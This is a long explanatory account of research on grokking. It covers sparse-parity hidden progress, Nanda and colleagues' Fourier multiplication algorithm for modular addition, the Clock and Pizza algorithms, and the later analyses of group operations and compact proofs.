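In July 2022, Barak, Edelman and colleagues at Harvard, Microsoft Research and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem studied a similar jump in networks trained on a different task, sparse parity (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*). Each input is a list of n bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network is not told which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and knowing two of the right three bits does not help predict the answer.

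For most of the networks, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose rapidly, reaching 100% in many runs. One natural explanation is that the network searches at random until it finds the right bits.

Barak and colleagues called this "stumbling in the dark" and gave several reasons to doubt it. A blind search over the weights should take time exponential in n, but the networks needed only about n to the power of some multiple of k. A search limited to groups of k bits would scale in much the same way, but it would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million training runs did. Wider networks, which could in effect run many searches in parallel, stopped getting faster beyond a certain size. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's starting weights rather than on the random batches.

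The last result is the hardest for Millidge's account to explain, because his random walk is driven by noise in the batches. A lack of early successes is easier to explain, since even a random walk takes time to cover the distance. His walk also begins only after the network has fitted its training data, but most of these experiments supplied fresh examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorize. The parity results therefore made his explanation less likely but did not test it directly.

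Barak and colleagues also showed mathematically where the useful signal comes from. Consider a single artificial neuron that starts with every weight equal to 1 and switches on when the sum of its inputs is positive. With a suitable loss, the average push that training gives to weight i is

average of (y · xᵢ · s)

where y is the correct answer, xᵢ is bit i, and s is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Since y is the product of the k hidden bits, multiplying it by xᵢ has one of two effects. If bit i is hidden, it cancels, because any bit times itself is 1, and a product of k − 1 bits remains. If bit i is irrelevant, it joins the others and makes a product of k + 1 bits.

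The average of s times a product of bits is a Fourier coefficient of s, which measures how strongly the neuron's on-off state correlates with that group of bits. The state is a majority vote of all the inputs, and when k is even, a majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller group. With five bits, two of them hidden, the push is 3/16 for each hidden bit and −1/16 for each of the others. This difference is the Fourier gap, and it is present from the first step.

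For larger problems the gap is too small to detect in one small batch of examples, but many steps in roughly the same direction can add up. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network learns parity this way if the batches are very large. They believed that training on small batches amplifies the same signal, but had no complete proof for ordinary networks.

They did have one for an artificial network in which the bits come in k blocks, with one hidden bit in each. The network adds up each block with adjustable weights and multiplies the k totals. If all the weights start at 1, the weight v on each hidden bit grows at a rate of v to the power k − 1. With k = 3, each doubling of v takes half as long as the one before. The weights on the hidden bits grow from the beginning, but the other bits obscure their effect until shortly before the end. For large inputs, the error stays above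 49% for almost all of the training time, although the calculation contains no randomness after the start. A sudden jump in accuracy is therefore compatible with steady progress in the weights.

This is where the idea of a progress measure in the later grokking work comes from. Barak and colleagues wrote that stochastic gradient descent was steadily improving under a "hidden progress measure", and they constructed one for parity:

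ρ = the largest change in any single weight since the start of training

The measure rose gradually while the loss stayed flat, and accuracy typically jumped once the measure passed a threshold. It also behaved differently when the network trained on noise. The choice of measure came from the theory, which had shown that the movement of the weights reveals the hidden bits. To find a comparable measure for another task, a researcher would need to know what the network was slowly building.

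Barak and colleagues connected their work to grokking in a short additional experiment, in which networks trained with weight decay on a small fixed set of parity examples first overfitted and generalized much later. Their main theorems do not cover this case, so it remained open whether hidden progress also explained the delay on modular addition.

### The missing algorithm

By the end of July 2022, none of these accounts had described the steps a trained transformer uses to turn two symbols into their sum modulo p. Thilak and colleagues' slingshot paper, from June, was about the training method.

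The conference version of the MIT paper supports this reading. Liu and colleagues had come closer to the algorithm than any other theorists, but they did not claim to have published it first. They credited Nanda and Lieberum with describing the circuit that transformers use for modular addition and tracking its formation during training.

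## How interpretability researchers worked out the modular addition algorithm

Nanda and colleagues supplied the missing algorithm, first in the forum post of August 2022 and then in the paper of January 2023. They trained a small transformer until it grokked addition modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it added. They then used the algorithm to examine what had been forming inside the network during the delay.

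### The network and the first clue

With p = 113, there are 12,769 pairs of numbers. The training set contained 30% of them, about 3,830, and the rest were for validation. The network received three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and gave its answer at the last one. It had a single layer and, going by the sizes of its matrices, about 227,000 weights. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 1, both matching OpenAI's usual settings.

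Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each epoch was a single step because every step used all the training examples. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but validation accuracy came close to 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Five networks with different random starting weights all showed the delay.

Tom Lieberum had found this setup by simplifying OpenAI's two-layer transformer. He showed that one layer was enough for grokking and that the network didn't need layer normalization, a rescaling step in standard transformers that complicates the algebra. Removing these parts left researchers with far less to decipher.

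Lieberum also noticed that the network's internal values were periodic, rising and falling at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. The input did not encode the order of the numbers, so any regular pattern across them had to come from training.

Nanda took over from there. In an interview published in February 2023, he told Filan that he needed "a week and a half of staring at the weights" to see what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine the account. He stressed that the algorithm looked obvious to him only in hindsight.

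### Tools from Anthropic

Nanda built on a method for interpreting transformers that he had helped develop at Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the transformer's equations in an equivalent form that is slower to run but easier for a person to follow.

In this form, each symbol has a running total called the residual stream. It starts as the symbol's embedding, the list of numbers the network stores for that symbol (128 numbers in the modular addition network). Each later part of the network reads from the total and adds its own output to it. Attention heads copy information from one symbol's stream to another's. Neurons then process that information, and a last matrix turns the final total into a score for every possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest score.

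Since the stream only adds things up, a researcher can multiply a matrix that writes to it by a later matrix that reads from it. The products, which Elhage and colleagues called virtual weights, show how one part of the network directly affects another. Elhage and colleagues also split each attention head into two calculations that a researcher can study separately. One determines which symbols the head takes information from, and the other determines what it copies.

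Nanda and colleagues used both ideas. In their network, two matrices connect the 512 neurons to the 113 possible answers. The researchers multiplied these matrices into a single table of 113 rows and 512 columns, which gives each neuron's effect on each answer's score. The table leaves out a route by which information can bypass the neurons, but blocking that route did not change the network's accuracy.

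The Anthropic framework was weakest on neuron layers, where the modular addition network does some of its most important computation. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied transformers without these layers, and reported much less success in understanding them. Nanda also needed a better way to write down what the neurons were doing.

The periodicity that Lieberum had seen suggested that the network's weights would look simpler after a Fourier transform. This transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus 56 pairs of waves. Each pair has a sine and a cosine that complete the same whole number of cycles, k, over the list, and k is called the frequency. The rewriting loses no information, and a periodic list that looks complicated as 113 separate values may need only one or two waves.

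### The algorithm step by step

Adding numbers modulo p is the same as combining rotations. On a clock with p hours, the number a corresponds to turning the hand by a/p of a full circle. Turning the hand a hours and then b hours adds the two numbers, and a full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so the remainder needs no separate calculation. The network does this on several clocks at once, each running at a different speed.

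For a clock with frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The embedding converts each input into a position on the circle, which takes two numbers:

a → cos(wa), sin(wa)  and  b → cos(wb), sin(wb)

Computing sines is easy for the network, although it looks like the hard part of the algorithm. The network only has to store the sine function's values for 113 symbols, not learn the function in general, and an embedding is a table that can store any values.

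This step also explains the circle that Power and colleagues saw, since plotting cos(wa) against sin(wa) puts the numbers on a circle. In their picture, they drew a line from each number to the one reached by adding 8. If the arithmetic was modulo 97, like most of their tables, a frequency of 12 would put those two numbers next to each other on the circle, because 12 × 8 = 96, one step short of a full turn of 97.

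Next, the network combines the two positions into the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Multiplying the waves is the difficult step, because most of a network's operations multiply an input by a fixed weight and cannot multiply one input by another, but attention can. If a head's attention to b depends on cos(wa) and the head copies cos(wb) from b, its output contains the product of the two. Two of the four heads worked roughly like this. The other two amplified the waves from the embedding, perhaps because weight decay had kept the embedding small. The neurons computed the remaining products.

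Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This amounts to turning the hand back by c and checking how close it is to the starting point. The score is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. Because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input, the network can store them as weights. It then adds up the scores from all its frequencies. Nanda and colleagues called this procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

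### An example with seven hours

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2.

With k = 1, each hour is a turn of about 51.4 degrees. The embedding gives cos(3w) = −0.90 and sin(3w) = 0.43 for 3, and cos(6w) = 0.62 and sin(6w) = −0.78 for 6. The identities then give cos(9w) = −0.22 and sin(9w) = 0.97. These are also the values for 2, because 9 and 2 are at the same place on a seven-hour clock.

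The table shows the score of every candidate answer for each of the three possible frequencies, and the total.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
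| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38, since its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.62. Another frequency puts the numbers around the circle in a different order, so different answers have the next-highest scores. Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. When the network adds each answer's three scores, the lead grows to 3.5.

The problem is much worse with 113 numbers, because a single frequency always gives some wrong answer a score of 0.9985, when the right answer scores 1. The probabilities the network assigns depend only on the differences between scores. To make the right answer 100 times as likely as a wrong answer that scores only 0.0015 less, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. That requires large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

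The network that Nanda studied in most detail used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6. Multiplying the scores by 2 is then enough for the same hundredfold advantage.

### Evidence that the network works this way

A person who knows some trigonometry can invent this algorithm, so its correctness is no evidence that the network uses it. To check, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in several parts of the network, then removed everything else to see what happened.

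In their Fourier transform of the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable size. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of them, which the paper calls the key frequencies. An embedding without wave structure would have shown all 56 at roughly similar strength. The small number of frequencies made it very likely that the network was computing with waves, but did not show what it did with them.

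If the network uses this algorithm, the table linking neurons to answers should need only ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. A version built from those ten alone differed from the real table by less than 0.55% of the real table's overall magnitude.

For each pattern, Nanda and colleagues then checked which combination of inputs the neurons were supplying. At frequency 14, the combination that feeds the cosine pattern was

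44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The trigonometric identity requires a minus sign and two equal coefficients, and the network's two coefficients differ by about 2%. Nobody had built the identity into the network. For each of the ten patterns, the identity's prediction explained between 93% and 98% of the variance, where 100% would be an exact match.

Most individual neurons fit the account as well. Of the 512 neurons, 433 had more than 85% of their variance explained by a formula with only one key frequency, while the other 79 fit less well. The formula could contain a constant, the waves in a and b, and products of two such waves. The 433 neurons therefore formed five groups, one for each clock. The formula describes these neurons' output but doesn't explain how a neuron that only adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero approximates a product.

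The researchers checked the whole algorithm against the network's final scores. The network gives 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.44 million in total. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), each with one adjustable coefficient, explained 95% of the variance in these scores.

A good fit can still miss something the network depends on, so the strongest evidence comes from ablation. This means removing part of what a network computes and measuring how the loss changes. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

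Both losses are tiny, and the network was already giving the right answer with near certainty, so the improvement itself hardly matters. But it suggests that the 5% of variance outside the five cosines was not helping. When the researchers did the opposite, removing the ten patterns from the neurons' output and keeping everything else, the loss rose to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

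The result was the same for neurons. Replacing the 433 well-fitted ones with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. A stricter replacement that kept only the parts corresponding to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) lowered the loss by 77%.

To check that the result wasn't a fluke of one network, Jess Smith trained others with different settings, and Lawrence Chan examined how far the results carried over. The four other networks with the same design each used three or four key frequencies, and which ones they used depended on the random starting weights. As in the first network, removing the key frequencies made performance worse than guessing, and removing all other frequencies improved it.

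The paper reports that every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalize used some version of the algorithm, including two-layer networks and networks trained on addition modulo 53 or 109. The fit was not always as close. For a network trained on 80% of the table, the cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the scores. For networks trained with a little dropout instead of weight decay, they explained 71% to 74%, and the embeddings did not show the same clear set of frequencies. The evidence for the algorithm is therefore strongest for the network that Nanda analyzed by hand.

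### Two measures of hidden progress

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could investigate how much of it was present earlier in training. They defined two quantities that they could compute for each copy of the network they had saved along the way.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the scores keep only the waves that the final algorithm uses, plus a constant. It measures how well the network would do if it had to rely on the general rule alone.
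- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the scores lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. It measures how well the network would do on those examples without the general rule.

A network that has only memorized its training examples has a high restricted loss, because it has not learned the rule, and a low excluded loss, because its answers do not depend on the rule. Once a network has switched entirely to the rule, its restricted loss is low and its excluded loss is high.

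The excluded loss depends on the assumption that memorized answers are spread thinly over all the frequencies. The key frequencies make up only 40 of the 12,769 wave components in the scores, so removing them should barely affect memorization. Nanda admitted to Filan that the assumption is not entirely obvious, since memorization might use the same components, but he thought it was probably fine in practice.

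The measures also involve an unusual intervention. A wave spans all the inputs and can't be found in the result for a single pair, so the researchers ran the network on all 12,769 pairs and then removed waves from the complete table of results. They never ran the network itself with a frequency missing. Nanda told Filan that this method was slightly weird and that people could reasonably object to it.

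### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues used the two measures to divide training into three phases, after which the network was stable.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Validation loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

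During memorization, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss. The network is getting better at its training examples without using the key frequencies, as it would if it were storing the answers one by one.

Circuit formation takes up most of the delay. The ordinary training and validation losses barely change for 8,000 epochs, but the excluded loss rises throughout, so the network is coming to depend on the rule even for examples it had already memorized. The restricted loss begins to fall, so the rule is starting to work on unseen pairs as well. The sum of the squared weights also falls, which Nanda and colleagues took as a sign that weight decay was driving the change.

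Validation accuracy jumps during cleanup, when the rule is already in place. The rule can do the whole task with smaller weights than the memorized answers need, so weight decay removes what is left of the memorization. The weights shrink sharply in this phase, and a measure that Chan added shows the embedding and the neuron-to-answer table concentrating on fewer frequencies.

Nanda told Filan that a network can contain a working rule and still fail on unseen pairs because memorization interferes with its answers. To do no worse than guessing on an unseen pair, the memorizing network would have to give every answer the same probability, and nothing in training rewards it for this. The memorized part therefore adds large, essentially random scores, which outweigh the rule's until cleanup removes them. The paper supports this with a plot showing that the network's accuracy when its scores contain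 only the key frequencies rises before its ordinary accuracy does.

The last two phases overlap somewhat. The restricted loss keeps falling substantially during cleanup, so the rule is still improving while the memorized answers disappear. The measures don't explain why cleanup is so quick. Nanda offered Filan several guesses but said the paper had no rigorous answer.

### Why this was not a random walk

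Nanda and colleagues rejected Millidge's random-walk explanation for their network. They wrote that the network made continuous progress toward the general rule, as Barak and colleagues had found for sparse parity.

The measures are biased toward showing progress because the researchers chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network. Any path that ends at a solution must approach it near the end, so even a random walk would show some late progress toward its endpoint.

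The network made progress well before its validation loss fell. The excluded loss began to rise as soon as memorization was complete and kept rising for about 8,000 epochs while the validation loss stayed flat. A random walk would not be expected to move steadily in one direction for that long. The other four networks with the same design went through the same phases. All five finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, although the later phases came at different times.

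A variant of the excluded loss can be computed without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using. It removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and records the largest resulting loss. Its curves looked broadly similar to those of the original excluded loss.

The training method is another reason to reject the random-walk explanation for this network. The network was trained on the entire training set at every step, so it grokked without any noise from random batches.

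These arguments apply to networks trained in this way. OpenAI's best-known run, on division, used no weight decay, while the one-layer networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without some form of regularization. The two kinds of run may have learned the general rule in different ways.

### What the method could not do

Nanda and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and named three limits. The analysis took much manual effort, even for a tiny network whose task needs a single circuit. The measures apply only to small networks on this one task, since a network that does not use these waves has no key frequencies to keep or remove. Although the measures change smoothly before the jump, the researchers knew of no threshold they could use to predict when it would come.

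The last limit matters most to anyone hoping for a warning before an AI system suddenly acquires a dangerous ability. When Filan raised it, Nanda agreed with the criticism. He added that the measures had another weakness, because the researchers had to understand the finished circuit before they could define them. The network had therefore already grokked by the time they could track its progress.

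Nanda had tried a crude forecast of when a network would grok. He condensed the network's scores at each point in training into two numbers and extended their path forward from epoch 8,000. This predicted grokking at about epoch 11,000, and the network grokked at about 10,500. But the forecast worked only when he chose the two numbers using data from all of training, including the part he was trying to predict. It failed when he used only data up to epoch 8,000. He warned that he might be misremembering the details.

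For larger models, he suggested that researchers first train a small model on a simplified version of the task, find the circuit there, and then look for signs of it in the large model. This would help only if the two models solved the task in the same way.

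## Whether the algorithm held up under later analysis

Nanda and colleagues analyzed one transformer in detail and reported that every network they had trained with weight decay used some version of the same algorithm once it generalized. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the description of that transformer, but they have also found networks of nearly the same design that add differently. It took longer to work out how far the account extends beyond addition, and part of that question is still open.

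### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues at MIT made the most direct test in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention, like the one Nanda studied, used the Fourier multiplication algorithm, which they called the Clock. In another network, they fixed the attention so that every head weighted every symbol equally, whatever the input. This network also learned to add perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, but it used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

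Fixing the attention matters because the Clock relies on adjustable attention to multiply waves. A head with fixed attention can only add the two embeddings, so the Pizza starts from their average.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the inputs | Two points on a circle, at angles wa and wb | The same |
| Combine them | Multiply waves to add the angles, which gives a point on the circle | Average the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle |
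| Adjust the result | Nothing to adjust | Double the midpoint's angle, using absolute values |
| Score candidate c | cos(w(a + b − c)) | cos(w(a + b − c)) times the midpoint's distance from the center |

The position of the midpoint follows from school trigonometry:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction in the second bracket depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center. These lines divide the disk into slices, and the network has to find the slice that contains the midpoint. The first factor can be negative, which moves the midpoint to the opposite side of the center. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity, because half a turn becomes a full turn. Neurons can double the angle using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The trained network did this with a more complicated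 combination.

The Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the center of the circle, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With a prime p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite numbers still get weak scores. In the earlier example of 3 + 6 on a seven-hour clock, the Clock gave the right answer a score of 1 at each of the three frequencies. The Pizza gives it 0.22, 0.90 and 0.62. The right answer's lead over the best wrong answers, which are now 5 and 6, falls from 3.5 to about 1.5.

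Networks compensate by using several circles. In the fixed-attention network, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, three gave 91.4%, and adding three more gave 100%. The added circles run at twice the frequency of the first three, which puts numbers that are nearly opposite on the first three next to each other.

The scores show which algorithm a network uses, because under the Pizza algorithm, but not the Clock, the right answer's score depends on how far apart a and b are. The fixed-attention network showed this dependence. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

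They then moved from one design to the other in small steps, using a setting α called the attention rate:

attention used = α · (learned attention) + (1 − α) · (fixed attention)

Networks with a low rate learned the Pizza and those with a high rate learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the Clock. The researchers attribute this to extra width helping the neurons more than it helps attention. Some networks may combine both algorithms.

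Many of their networks did not use circles. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve, which the researchers left to analyze later. The percentages do not apply directly to networks like Nanda's, because the runs covered every attention rate from 0 to 1, but they show that a claim about "every network" depends heavily on which networks a researcher trains.

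### How the neurons multiply

The original analysis had left open how the neurons approximate a product.

In January 2023, the month in which Nanda and colleagues released their paper, Andrey Gromov published a solution for a simpler network. It has two layers and no attention, and its neurons square their totals. Gromov wrote down weights that solve modular addition without any training. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, restate them; the team, from the University of Maryland and Meta AI, includes Gromov. Each neuron has one frequency and two random shifts, φ and ψ. Apart from a common scale, its weights are

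cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + ψ) for the inputs, and cos(wc + φ + ψ) for candidate answer c

Squaring the neuron's total produces the product 2·cos(wa + φ)·cos(wb + ψ), which contains the wave cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ). Multiplying that wave by the output weight gives

½ · cos(w(a + b − c)) + a term that still contains the shifts

The other terms in the square also keep their shifts. Because the shifts are random, all of these terms cancel when summed over many neurons, while the useful term adds up. A wide enough network with these weights gets every sum right.

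Such weights show what a network could do, but a trained network might do something else. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected that Gromov had shown only that each trained neuron had roughly one frequency, which is not enough to establish that the network follows his formula. Doshi and colleagues tested part of the claim more strongly by training a network on half of the addition table, with wrong answers for 35% of the training examples. The network learned both the rule and the wrong answers. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, it stopped reproducing the wrong answers but stayed accurate on unseen pairs. Removing the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect. The network therefore relied on its periodic neurons to apply the rule, although the experiment did not test how their shifts fit together.

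Yip and colleagues, including Lawrence Chan from the original team, studied ordinary neurons in Pizza transformers. They pointed out that Zhong and colleagues had established what the neuron layer does by running every possible input, but had not explained how the layer does it.

They found two regularities in the weights. Each neuron mostly responds to one frequency, and its output wave has almost exactly twice the shift of its input wave. The shifts are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. To see why this helps, write ReLU for the rule that replaces negative totals with zero. Applied to a wave, it gives

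ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + ½·cos x + (2/3π)·cos 2x − …

The third term has the doubled angle that the Pizza needs. Weighting each neuron's output by a wave with twice its shift, and adding over all shifts, cancels the other terms:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

where the integral runs over one full turn. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral the way a calculus student approximates the area under a curve, with one rectangle per neuron. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers.

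Their work also made the two algorithms harder to tell apart. The scores of supposed Pizza networks can look more like the Clock's, because the extra circles at twice the frequency make up for the weak scores of nearly opposite numbers. Zhong and colleagues had thought those circles hardly mattered to the final answer. A researcher who looks only at the scores could therefore mistake a network that averages its inputs for one that multiplies them.

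The explanation covers transformers with fixed attention. It does not settle exactly how the neurons in Nanda's transformer did their share of the multiplying.

### Why training produces waves

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues in Yale's statistics and data science department followed the waves from the start of training to the finished network. They trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, mostly using the complete table.

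Each neuron in the Yale networks used one frequency and showed the same doubled shift that Yip and colleagues had reported. But all 11 possible frequencies appeared, at about equal strength, whereas Nanda's transformer relied on five of 56. The method therefore does not require a small set of key frequencies, though some networks use one. The Yale networks had no attention and many neurons for a small table, and either could explain the difference.

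In their account the neurons vote. Each neuron's contribution contains the useful wave and some noise that depends on its shift, and the noise cancels within a group of neurons whose shifts are evenly spread. With squaring neurons, what remains is the useful wave multiplied by cos²(w(a − b)/2), which is the Pizza's weakness again. The product is equal to

½·cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2b − c))

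Summing this over all frequencies gives a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. The seven-hour example shows the same pattern, since doubling 3 and 6 gives 6 and 5, the two best wrong answers. The right answer still scores highest, and He and colleagues proved that large enough weights can make the network's confidence in it as high as one likes.

Changing the neurons' activation function after training supports this account. Accuracy stayed at 100% when ReLU was replaced with the absolute value or square of each neuron's summed input, but fell to about 4%, the same as guessing, when it was replaced with the sum itself or its cube. ReLU equals half the summed input plus half its absolute value, and the first term cancels across the neurons. This also makes Gromov's neurons, which square their summed input, a better model of ordinary ReLU neurons than they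 might seem.

Another line of theory explains why waves are a good solution. A network's margin is how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score, and limiting the size of the weights limits the margin. Morwani and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in one-hidden-layer networks with squaring neurons, the weights that achieve the largest margin within such a limit have the form interpretability researchers had found, which for modular addition is waves. The theorem measures the size of the weights in a non-standard way, as He and colleagues note. It gives some reason to expect waves, but it does not show that ordinary training finds them.

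A study by He and colleagues examined the training process. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain every frequency. If the weights are small, the frequencies grow without affecting one another. A frequency grows faster if it starts out strong and if its output shift is already close to twice its input shift. The frequency with the best combination of the two soon outgrows the rest and becomes the neuron's only frequency. They proved this for squaring neurons early in training. The result offers an explanation for why the key frequencies depend on the random starting weights, which Nanda and colleagues had observed but could not explain.

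McCracken and colleagues claimed in 2025 that a single abstract algorithm covers different architectures. That is compatible with the MIT result if the description is general enough. The Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on circles and add up cosine scores from several frequencies, but the Clock multiplies and the Pizza averages. Predicting a network's mistakes requires knowing which it uses, because only the Pizza is weak on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle.

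### From numbers to permutations

Interpretability researchers had meanwhile extended the algorithm to other tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks trained on similar tasks learn similar algorithms. They used group operations, which include modular addition and the composition of permutations. SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, supported Chughtai's work.

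The extension relies on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition, the matrix of a rotates the plane by the angle wa, and multiplying two such matrices adds the angles. Permutations have matrices too. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Replace a and b with their matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
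2. Multiply the matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. It is largest when c is the right answer.

For modular addition, the trace is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Fourier multiplication algorithm is a special case, and each key frequency corresponds to a representation.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this in detail on a network without attention that had learned S5, the permutations of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. One records only whether a permutation is even or odd, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Removing the matrix products of the larger representation from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The two measures of hidden progress also behaved as they had for modular addition.

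Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks of two designs on seven mathematical groups. They reported the same algorithm each time, but which representations the networks used, how many they used and the order in which these appeared varied with the random starting weights. They concluded that networks share general principles but not specific circuits, so a researcher cannot learn how networks in general behave by analyzing only one.

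The neurons for the larger representation fitted the account poorly, since the products ρ(ab) explained only about 11% of their variance, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately explained 77%. The researchers argued that only the products affected the answer, because removing the rest did not hurt performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiments on permutations of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except in the trivial even-or-odd case. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, and those values matched cosets. The team worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and at Brown University and the University of Geneva.

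A coset here is a set of permutations that share a property, such as moving the card in place 1 to place 5. Suppose the first of two shuffles moves the card in place 1 to place m, and the second moves the card in place n to place 5. The combined shuffle moves the card from place 1 to place 5 exactly when m = n. A neuron can check this by adding one number that depends on m and another that depends on n. In the paper's example, the numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and their negatives for the other, so the total is zero exactly when m = n. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of places, a network can identify any permutation of five objects.

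A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when its total is negative, so it cannot distinguish a match from half of the mismatches. Networks need a second neuron with reversed signs to detect those mismatches. The network should therefore improve if ReLU is replaced with an absolute value after training. In tests on 128 networks, this change reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement the matrix account does not predict. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution cut accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the coset account requires.

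The output weights of neurons that matched the same coset had an average correlation of 81%. For neurons that matched different cosets of the same general type, the correlation was about zero, even though those neurons often belonged to the same representation. The networks were therefore organized more by coset than by representation. Stander and colleagues also proved that scores based on counting shared cosets would correlate with the traces that Chughtai and colleagues had measured, which meant that much of the earlier evidence was consistent with both accounts.

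In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), Wilson Wu of the University of Colorado Boulder and three independent researchers found that both teams had seen part of the same structure. They extracted small sets of points from the weights. For permutations of four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Every permutation of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, and the matrices for these movements form a representation. Each corner can land in four places, so a number that depends only on where it lands takes four values, one for each coset. In the circuit they describe, neurons compare pairs of such points, and no step multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) as a general matrix product.

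The dispute did not undermine the original result. Cosets come from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the larger one, and addition modulo a prime such as 113 has only trivial subgroups. So the coset account, at least in this exact form, does not apply to Nanda's transformer.

### Turning an interpretation into a proof

Two careful teams had explained the same networks differently, and each had experiments supporting its explanation. Jason Gross and colleagues had meanwhile proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They developed it on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Gross then co-wrote the studies by Wu and by Yip that applied the test to groups and modular addition.

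The test turns an interpretation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network. The guarantee must hold even if the interpretation is wrong. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but it takes a long time and requires no understanding. A program that does no computation can guarantee only 0%. A good interpretation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy with less computation than trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to evaluate explanations of this type, regardless of how researchers found them.

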